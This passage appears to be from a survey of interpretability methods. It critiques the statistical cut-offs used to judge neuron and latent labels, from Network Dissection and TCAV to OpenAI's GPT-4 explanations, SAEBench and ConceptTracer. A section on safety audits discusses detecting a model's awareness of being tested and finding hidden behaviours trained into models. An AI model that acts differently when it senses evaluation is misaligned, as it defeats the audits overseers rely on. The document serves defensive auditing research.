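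A cut-off based on human judgement is better than one chosen by habit, but this one is lenient. Neurons that passed averaged 0.75 and those below the cut-off averaged 0.53, so a neuron that barely passes probably scores somewhere in between. The ratings also cover only the images that activate each neuron most. When the researchers sampled more widely, descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but were often only slightly related to images in the top 1% and 5%. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of images for each high-level concept.

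The score also depends on the set-up. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, counted interpretable neurons during training using a similarity cut-off, which they advise tuning for each labelling tool. Their broad findings, such as more object and scene neurons in later layers, held at cut-offs of both 0.1 and 0.3. When they set the cut-off too high, no neurons in some layers counted as interpretable.

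*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) replaced 0.16 with the average similarity in each layer. Across layers, this gave a cut-off of about 0.17 for three vision transformers and 0.21 for a fourth, DINOv2. It was also 0.21 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network included for comparison. A neuron with a similarity of 0.19 would therefore usually pass in the first three transformers but fail in DINOv2. All the models had the same images and words, so DINOv2's neurons may be easier to describe, or its scores may just run higher. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human ratings for each model.

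Using the average also means that some neurons pass in any layer whose scores vary, even a layer of random directions. In the vision transformers, roughly 310–330 of the 768 neurons in a layer passed. Dorszewski and colleagues cite these similar counts as evidence that labels are no less reliable in early layers, but the rule would produce similar counts even if every label in the early layers were poor. The rule works better for their main purpose, comparing the kinds of concepts found in different layers.

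### INVERT

Network Dissection often reports very low IoU scores. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) worried that some were chance matches. Their tool, INVERT, averages a unit's activations over each image, picks the concept with the highest AUC, and applies a Mann–Whitney test to check whether that AUC differs from 0.5. The explanations they present are significant at the 0.05 level.

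That significance level suits a concept chosen in advance. In a dataset with 50,000 images and 50 per class, an AUC of 0.58 is enough to pass. But a unit unrelated to all 1,000 classes would still have a best AUC of about 0.63, with a p-value near 0.001. A Bonferroni correction would raise the AUC needed to pass to about 0.67. With only ten images per concept, the best AUC among 1,000 unrelated concepts would be nearly 0.8.

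INVERT's single-concept labels had an average AUC of about 0.90 in tests on Broden images, so most of them are probably not chance matches. But precision can still be low at that AUC. Under the equal-variance model, a threshold exceeded by 0.1% of other images would catch about 10% of a class. For a class of 50 images among about 50,000 others, that is 5 hits and 50 false alarms.

INVERT can also combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Allowing two concepts per label instead of one raised the average AUC from about 0.90 to above 0.99. Part of this increase probably comes from combinations that apply to very few images. A label that fits only one image passes the significance test if that image is in the unit's top 2.5%. INVERT has a setting for the minimum share of images that a label must fit, and this choice affects the AUC. For one unit, the AUC was 0.96 for a label that fitted 0.3%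 of images and 0.82 for one that fitted 1.6%.

The tools can give conflicting results for the same units. In the last block of a ResNet-18 network, the labels with the highest AUC had an average IoU of 0.006, far below Network Dissection's cut-off. The labels with the highest IoU had an average IoU of 0.058 and an average AUC of 0.84. In the previous block, the highest-IoU labels had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

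Bykov and colleagues also scored output neurons, whose concepts are known. In one object-detection network, the average IoU was 0.84 for the right label and 0.008 for a random one. In another network, random labels averaged 0.0007. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore about 5 times the chance level in the first network and nearly 60 times in the second.

A significance test can't detect a concept that is missing from the list of candidate concepts. INVERT labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

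### TCAV

TCAV (2018) tests directions instead of single units and measures their influence on the output. The user supplies images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV fits a linear classifier that separates their activations from those of random images. The score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises the output for that class. Because a single score could arise by chance, the user repeats this with many sets of random images and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ from the chance level. The original paper also used a Bonferroni correction.

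This is a stronger design than a single score with a fixed cut-off, but the p-value depends on how many times the user repeats the fit. Suppose the average score is 0.52, meaning that the concept raises the output for 52% of the images, while the chance level is 0.50 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. The difference from chance is 0.6 standard errors with 10 runs and 4.5 with 500, although the effect is equally small in both cases. The runs also use the same concept images and zebra images, so repeating them can't show whether another set of striped pictures would give the same result.

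It would be better to set a minimum difference from the random score and to resample the concept images too. The correction for multiple tests should cover every combination of concept, class and layer that the user tried. A high score is not enough without the significance test, because even a random direction can get the maximum score, as Janik and Sankaran noted.

### Concept induction

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) labelled 64 neurons in a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, a reasoning program proposed a label that fitted images reaching at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation but not images reaching at most 20%. They then searched Google Images for the label and confirmed it if at least 80% of about 80 pictures activated the neuron.

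Thirty-two labels passed the rule, but it checks only how often a neuron is active on pictures that match its label. A typical one of these neurons, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of snowy mountains and 53% of other pictures. If 1% of pictures showed snowy mountains, only 2% of the pictures that activated the neuron would show one. The "fence" neuron was active on 99% of fences and 78% of other pictures. A neuron active that often would have about a 37% chance of passing with an unrelated label.

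The threshold is probably the main problem. The published medians imply that any activation above zero counted as a detection. The snowy-mountain neuron's median activation was 5.99 on snowy mountains and 0.23 on other pictures, so a higher threshold would remove many false alarms.

Sen Sarma and colleagues ran a second test on about 20 new pictures per label, using activation strength. In 29 of 32 cases, the labelled pictures activated the neuron significantly more strongly (p < 0.05). At most one or two cases would pass by chance, and 26 of the 29 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests. Because the pictures were new, this is good evidence of an association. However, the hit rate on these pictures was below 80% for five of the confirmed neurons, all of which had only narrowly passed the first test.

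An earlier study of the method, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), examined false alarms. A neuron labelled "central reservation" was active on 85% of pictures without one when any activation counted, but on only 20% when the threshold was 40% of the neuron's maximum activation, and on 3% when it was 60%. Requiring several neurons to be active at once also reduced false alarms. One skyscraper neuron was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures, while three neurons were all active on 95% of skyscraper pictures and 29% of others.

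However, the study confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of strong activations for which the label is wrong (1 minus precision). A "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12% of pictures without a buffet, and the study concludes that the label is wrong in at most about 12% of cases when the neuron is that active. If 1% of pictures showed buffets, the label would be wrong in about 94% of those cases, even if the hit rate stayed at the 84% measured with a threshold of zero. The false-alarm rate also rose to 26% on a second set of images.

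### Whether hidden units are object detectors

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to recognise scenes had developed object detectors. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, dispute such claims. They describe the 2014 paper's rule as requiring more than 75% of the 60 images that most activate a unit to show the same thing.

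Gale and colleagues tested this rule and several other measures on AlexNet, an early image network, using about 720,000 images that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and the unit had a high score, 0.92, on the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used. But the dataset had 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 images had a hit rate of just 5%, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all.

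They also tried the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The difference was 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold didn't show monarchs. They call this figure the false-alarm rate, although it is 1 minus precision. Their other numbers imply that at most about 12% of the images without monarchs exceeded the threshold and that at least 1.3% of the images above it showed monarchs, slightly more than they report. Precision is so low mainly because only one image in 580 shows a monarch. If half the images showed monarchs, precision would be at least 88%.

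This threshold is a poor choice for a concept as rare as monarchs, because it ignores how common the concept is. But the units also did poorly with stricter thresholds. No unit in AlexNet ranked more than 8% of any class's images above every image from other classes, and allowing 5% of the active images to come from other classes gave similar results.

Gale and colleagues then examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in three networks. None met the 75% rule, and for one unit, none of the top 60 images counted as a bus. These units are therefore poor tools for finding pictures of buses, but the result is weaker evidence against the original scores, which measured how well a unit marks bus pixels on a different set of images. The test images also came from ImageNet, which gives each image only one label, so a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a false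 alarm even if it had a bus in the background.

They accept that these units may carry information. They think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs.

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the standard for an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. One option they mention requires some threshold to give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Any unit that meets this standard has an IoU above one-third, measured over images, because hits outnumber each type of error. Latent A meets it. Latent B's false alarms far outnumber its hits at the current threshold, but it could still qualify at a higher one.

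## Cut-offs in tools for language models

Most tools for image networks pick a label from a fixed list of concepts. For language models, researchers more often ask another language model to write the label. They don't have to prepare a list or mark which passages contain the concept, but as a result they don't count hits and misses. Instead, they score the label by how well a model given only that label can predict when the component is active.

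### OpenAI's cut-off of 0.8

OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. For latent A, it would work like this:

1. GPT-4 receives passages on which A is highly active, with A's activation on each token, and writes a label such as "contract language".
2. GPT-4 then receives the label and other passages, without the activations, and predicts A's activation on each token.
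3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI labelled about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the labels (0.6%) scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that, according to GPT-4, these labels accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, so "most" is fair for the passages tested. But OpenAI tested each label on only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random, and samples like this rarely reveal that a label is too broad.

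### Testing GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these 1,700 labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. To measure the hit rate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

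The average hit rate was 0.64 and the average precision was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. (The paper swaps the names precision and recall.) When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The labels are far better than chance, but on average, half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its label.

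An obvious objection is that OpenAI's claim was about strong activations, while this test also counts the weakest ones. Another result in the study suggests that this explains only a small part of the errors. Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations, which let each probe set its own threshold. For single neurons, F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. They then gave the probes more neurons, choosing either those with the most similar labels or random ones:

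| Neurons given to the probe | F1, most similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A probe on 16 random neurons did almost as well, so an F1 of 0.73 is very weak evidence that the labels identified the right neurons.

A higher cut-off probably wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation between F1 and the GPT-4 score among these 300 labels was −0.1. But all of them had scored at least 0.8, so the score may still be useful for rejecting much worse labels.

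Some of the difficulty comes from the labels' wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", and it is unclear whether the label "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" predicts activity on "1995". Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which probably made the labels look better than they would in use.

### The intervention test

The second test measured whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their labels. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly and that depend on one concept. In their introductory example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They replace a neuron's activation with its value from the same sentence about the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". The score was the share of input pairs for which the output changed as predicted.

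The actual tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 27% of OpenAI's labels. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons in three ways and patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

| Ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence that GPT-4's label matches the concept | About the same as random on most tasks, somewhat better for numbers |
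| Random | Lowest, as expected |
| Activity on the concept's tokens and inactivity on others | Much better than either |

On most tasks, using GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit would therefore have worked about as well as choosing them at random. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activity accounted for 80% of the effect. The activity ranking had an advantage, because the researchers computed it on tokens from the test inputs, but it still shows that neurons with a strong effect existed and that GPT-4's labels mostly missed them.

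Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This is good evidence against using one labelled neuron to control the model. It is weaker evidence against the labels themselves, and doesn't show that every label is wrong, because redundancy can hide the effect of a single neuron.

### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out another weakness of predicting activations token by token. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only in certain contexts. A model given a broad label could predict that the latent is active on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

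In the alternative, detection, a model judges which whole passages activate the latent. For each latent, EleutherAI draws five passages from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random passages on which the latent is inactive. This improves on using only the top passages because it includes weak activations. The sample has 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so a judge that always answered "active" would be right 71% of the time. The two groups therefore need equal weight in the score.

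With equal weights, the detection score is easy to relate to the earlier counts. Suppose the judge recognises the concept perfectly and predicts activity whenever the label fits. It is then right about a share of the active passages equal to the latent's precision. For a rare concept, it is right about nearly all the inactive ones. So

detection score ≈ (precision + 1) ÷ 2

Here are the scores for latents A and B, and for an invented latent that is active on just 100 contract passages:

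| Latent and label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "contract language" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| A, "formal legal writing" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| B, "contract language" | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Active on 100 contract passages, "contract language" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A detection cut-off of 0.8 amounts to a minimum precision of about 0.6. It puts almost no limit on misses, so the latent that misses 90% of contracts gets a nearly perfect score.

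Fuzzing is like detection but works on tokens. The researcher marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a label that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Comparing the two scores could therefore show that a label like "the word stop" leaves out context. The paper also describes surprisal scoring, which tests whether the label helps a language model predict the text of activating passages more than that of other passages.

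Fuzzing scores are a poor basis for a cut-off, however. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning and rescored them. Differences between latents that persisted across rewordings accounted for 82% and 93% of the variance in detection scores in their two models, but only 24% and 27% of the variance in fuzzing scores. Whether a latent passes a fuzzing cut-off may therefore depend more on how its label is worded than on the latent itself.

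The choice of text also affects the scores. In their smaller model, the average score for predicting activations ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, so a cut-off of 0.65 would be above the average on one corpus and below it on another. They recommend that researchers report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of random draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

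### Ratings, benchmarks and public catalogues

Anthropic's early feature studies relied more on ratings. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* summarises the 2023 study, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents and compared latents with neurons in a blinded human evaluation. According to Cammarata, the median neuron got 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Blinding is a good control because a rater who knew which items were latents might have looked harder for patterns in them. The study compared two groups, so it didn't need a pass mark for individual latents.

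In the 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, each of Claude 3 Opus's ratings from 0 to 3 has a written definition, but the scale doesn't specify what share of a latent's activity must be rated 3 for the latent to count as representing a concept.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of detection that is scored by the share of passages the judge classifies correctly. It also tests sparse probing, feature absorption, and the removal of unwanted knowledge or spurious correlations. The benchmark compares whole autoencoders, so a high average score is poor evidence for any particular label. A high average may also be poor evidence that the latents come from the model's training, as the comparisons with random networks showed.

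*CE-Bench* (2025) uses contrasting texts to score latents and subtracts a penalty of α times a sparsity measure. It sets α by searching for the value that gives the best agreement with existing methods, and it treats SAEBench's results as the ground truth. Close agreement between the two benchmarks is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

Many of these labels and scores reach other researchers through Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals. It hosts the results browser for SAEBench and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' overview of circuit-tracing research, a collaboration between five organisations. It also covers methods other than autoencoders. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*) released an interactive demonstration there of a method that needs no dictionary of latents. A label cited from a catalogue like this is best treated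 as a candidate until the person citing it knows how it was scored.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for the components that predict it, so it needs concept labels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven language models for more than 100 concepts in ten categories. It used F1 to measure how well probes limited to k neurons predicted each concept. If F1 is high at k = 1 and barely rises with more neurons, a single neuron carries most of the information the probe can find. If F1 keeps rising, the information is spread across several neurons.

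An F1 cut-off is meaningful only relative to a baseline. One baseline is a probe that labels every input as positive. Its hit rate is 1 and its precision equals the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π ÷ (1 + π), which is 0.67 on a balanced dataset and 0.02 at a base rate of 1%. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore barely above the baseline on balanced data but far above it for a rare concept in ordinary text.

SAEBench applies the same idea to latents but reports accuracy. Chanin notes that the benchmark later gained a second version of the test alongside the original, so a reported score should include the version name.

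### Saliency and selectivity

Two 2026 studies include a significance test in the score. Both examine TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and use hospital records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. The methods would work equally well on a language model, because they need only activations and concept labels.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, start from the mutual information between each neuron and each concept. They define

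surprisal = −ln(share of neurons with at least as much information about the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept ÷ total surprisal for all concepts

The method uses surprisal to measure saliency, which is how strongly a neuron stands out for a concept. If a neuron's surprisals for C concepts are independent under the null hypothesis, a selectivity of s has a p-value of (1 − s)^(C − 1). The method multiplies the smaller of the saliency and selectivity p-values by 2NC to correct for testing two measures across N neurons and C concepts.

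They tested the best neuron–concept pair for each of four medical prediction tasks, and two were significant. In the clearest case, a neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations (p = 0.000002). But this test has two problems.

First, surprisal can never be significant. Even the top-ranked neuron has a p-value of 1/N, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. In one task, the best pair had the highest possible surprisal and a corrected p-value of 1.00. Selectivity effectively decides the result, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, so the test doesn't support their claim of statistically significant saliency.

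The independence assumption is a more serious problem. The published p-value implies about 20 concepts, and the neuron's average surprisal for the other 19 was only about 0.12, compared with an expected 1, so it ranked near the bottom for most of them. A neuron that carries little information about anything would also rank near the bottom for most concepts, and it would look extremely selective if it ranked highly for just one by luck. Knauer and Rodner list the assumption as a limitation.

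*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) fixes much of this. It uses the normalised mutual information itself as the saliency score, instead of a rank. It shuffles the records, keeping each record's concept labels together, and recomputes all the scores. It then compares each real score with each shuffle's highest score anywhere in the network. A neuron-concept pair passes if fewer than 5% of shuffles contain a score that high. This accounts for the search across pairs without assuming that neurons or concepts are independent, which makes it one of the best-justified rules here.

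Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed. The two concepts with significant results in the first study, congenital malformations and transport accidents, were not among the best matches in the second. The second study used a different model version, concept list and measures, so this isn't clear evidence of a failure to replicate.

Passing the cut-off doesn't mean that the association is large. Selectivity also depends on which concepts are on the list. If a latent carried information only about "contract language", its selectivity would be 1. Adding "agreements" to the list, with the same labels as "contract language", would reduce the latent's selectivity to 0.5.

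### Labels in safety audits

A wrong label does more harm when developers use it to judge whether a model is safe. For example, they might conclude from a model's activations, rather than its output, that it is aware of being tested.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applies it to alignment audits, among other uses. The lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, even if it never does, by averaging how strongly small changes in a layer's activations affect the output. The researchers also intervene on these representations, which is better evidence than a readout alone.

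An auditor who uses a readout like this still needs a rule for when a concept counts as present. Suppose the lens ranks 150,000 possible tokens, 30 of which relate to testing, and the auditor looks for any of those 30 in the top ten. If the rankings were random, about one readout in 500 would contain one. A transcript of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers gives 60,000 readouts, so about 120 would contain one by chance. Finding "test" somewhere in the transcript would therefore not be evidence of the concept without a baseline for comparison.

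Random rankings are also too weak a null hypothesis, because a model reading about school exams will have test-related concepts active without being aware that anyone is testing it. The auditor could present the same task as an evaluation and as ordinary use, then add ordinary tasks that mention tests as a second control. To claim awareness, the auditor would need to find more readouts about testing in the evaluation than in either control. To show that awareness affects behaviour, the auditor would also have to suppress the representation and compare the result with the effect of suppressing other representations of similar strength.

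Changing the lens can also move the cut-off. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, discards noisy groups of activations and filters out spurious tokens. They found that it identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. An auditor should fix the token filter before looking at the transcript, because otherwise deciding which tokens are "spurious" becomes part of the search.

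In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with simpler alternatives, a sensible standard for practical use. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, labels and J-lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Because the researchers knew which behaviours were there, tests like these could be used to calibrate a cut-off for audits.

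### Two claims about neurons

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, whereas OpenAI's 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models and tools may explain much of the difference, as Cammarata argues, but the criteria were also very different.

Cammarata's criterion allows small related offshoots. One neuron responds mainly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count depends on how far down the activation range the researcher looks, as Cammarata acknowledges. Another 7% or so of poles have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary.

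Researchers also risk finding a single job for a component only because they have rewritten its label. Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape shared by both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. This may well be right, but two unrelated things nearly always have something in common. Researchers can test the new label by showing the network V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars without the V shape.

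In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues used a more explicit criterion. They grouped each neuron's activations by how the neuron interacts with the rest of the network, and concluded that most neurons in a different Qwen model have either one such group or one that matters far more than the others. They also had a judge use each neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and the judge was right 95% of the time.

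That accuracy tells us almost nothing about how often passages that fit the description activate the neuron. Suppose half the test passages activated the neuron, the other half were random text, and the neuron is active on 1% of ordinary passages. Then every ordinary passage that the judge said fit the description would activate the neuron if all the judge's errors were missed activations, but only about 9% would if all the errors were on random text. Testing against passages similar to the activating ones would be stricter and would probably bring the accuracy below 95%.

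Tigges and colleagues focus on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which make up 6% of the total. inneratom-ai's results suggest this range would leave out more in other models. To keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token and the smallest needs 37.9%. The extreme 6% could therefore include at most 28% of the needed activations in the largest model and 16% in the smallest. These percentages understate the importance of the extremes, because the strongest activations matter most, but a description that fits only the extremes would still leave out most of the activations these models need.

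Shone and Dunlap's figure in Part 1, about 1% or less, is instead the share of sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once. The "John" neuron from their study passes this test easily, although it responds to unrelated subjects. Its automated description, based on when it is active, doesn't mention "John".

The two results therefore don't confirm each other, even though 90% and 1% both sound favourable. One counts poles and the other counts individual cases. The published figures allow some stricter rules to be calculated, but not all:

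| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A pole has one main job (Cammarata) | About 90% of poles |
| Both poles of a neuron must have one main job each | 80–90% of neurons, or 81% if the poles are independent |
| A pole must have one job and no offshoots | Can't be calculated |
| A neuron adds two unrelated concepts in a single case (Shone and Dunlap) | About 1% of cases or fewer |
| A neuron fails if this happens in any of 100 cases | At a rate of 1%, between 1% and 100% of neurons, or 63% if the cases are independent |
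| A neuron must also respond to only one subject | Can't be calculated |

The lower end of the 1–100% range seems more likely. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so the exceptions probably cluster in particular neurons.

Some researchers remain unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' study, as saying that the essay is little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks more than 99.99% of what happens inside the leading models is still a mystery. This doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, since a researcher could name the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

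### The cut-offs compared

The last two columns list only what is part of each rule, since several of these studies ran other controls separately.

| Tool or study | Score | Cut-off | Justification | Null | Correction for search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron labels | Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0.8 | The label accounts for most strong activity | None | None |
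| Huang and colleagues | F1 between label and activity | None | Measures misses and false alarms | Random pairs of label and neuron | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Human rating, 0–14 | None | Compares latents with neurons | Neurons, rated blind | None |
| Templeton and colleagues | Model's rating, 0–3 | None | Each rating has a written meaning | None | None |
| EleutherAI's detection | Passages the judge classifies correctly | None | Covers weak as well as strong activations | Random inactive passages | None |
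| *SAEBench* | Average detection accuracy, among others | None | Ranks autoencoders | Guessing | None |
| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | F1 of a probe on k neurons | None | Shows how concentrated the information is | None | None |
| Knauer and Rodner | Surprisal and selectivity | p < 0.05 | Convention | Independent scores | Bonferroni, all pairs |
| Knauer and colleagues | Mutual information and selectivity | p < 0.05 | Convention | Shuffled records | Highest score in each shuffle |
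| Cammarata | Number of main jobs per pole | One | Judgement about what counts as one thing | None | None |
| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of causal roles per neuron | One, or one that dominates | Effect on the model's computation | Random directions | None |
| Shone and Dunlap, Part 1 | Unrelated concepts added at once | Fewer than two | What a neuron adds matters more than what activates it | None | None |
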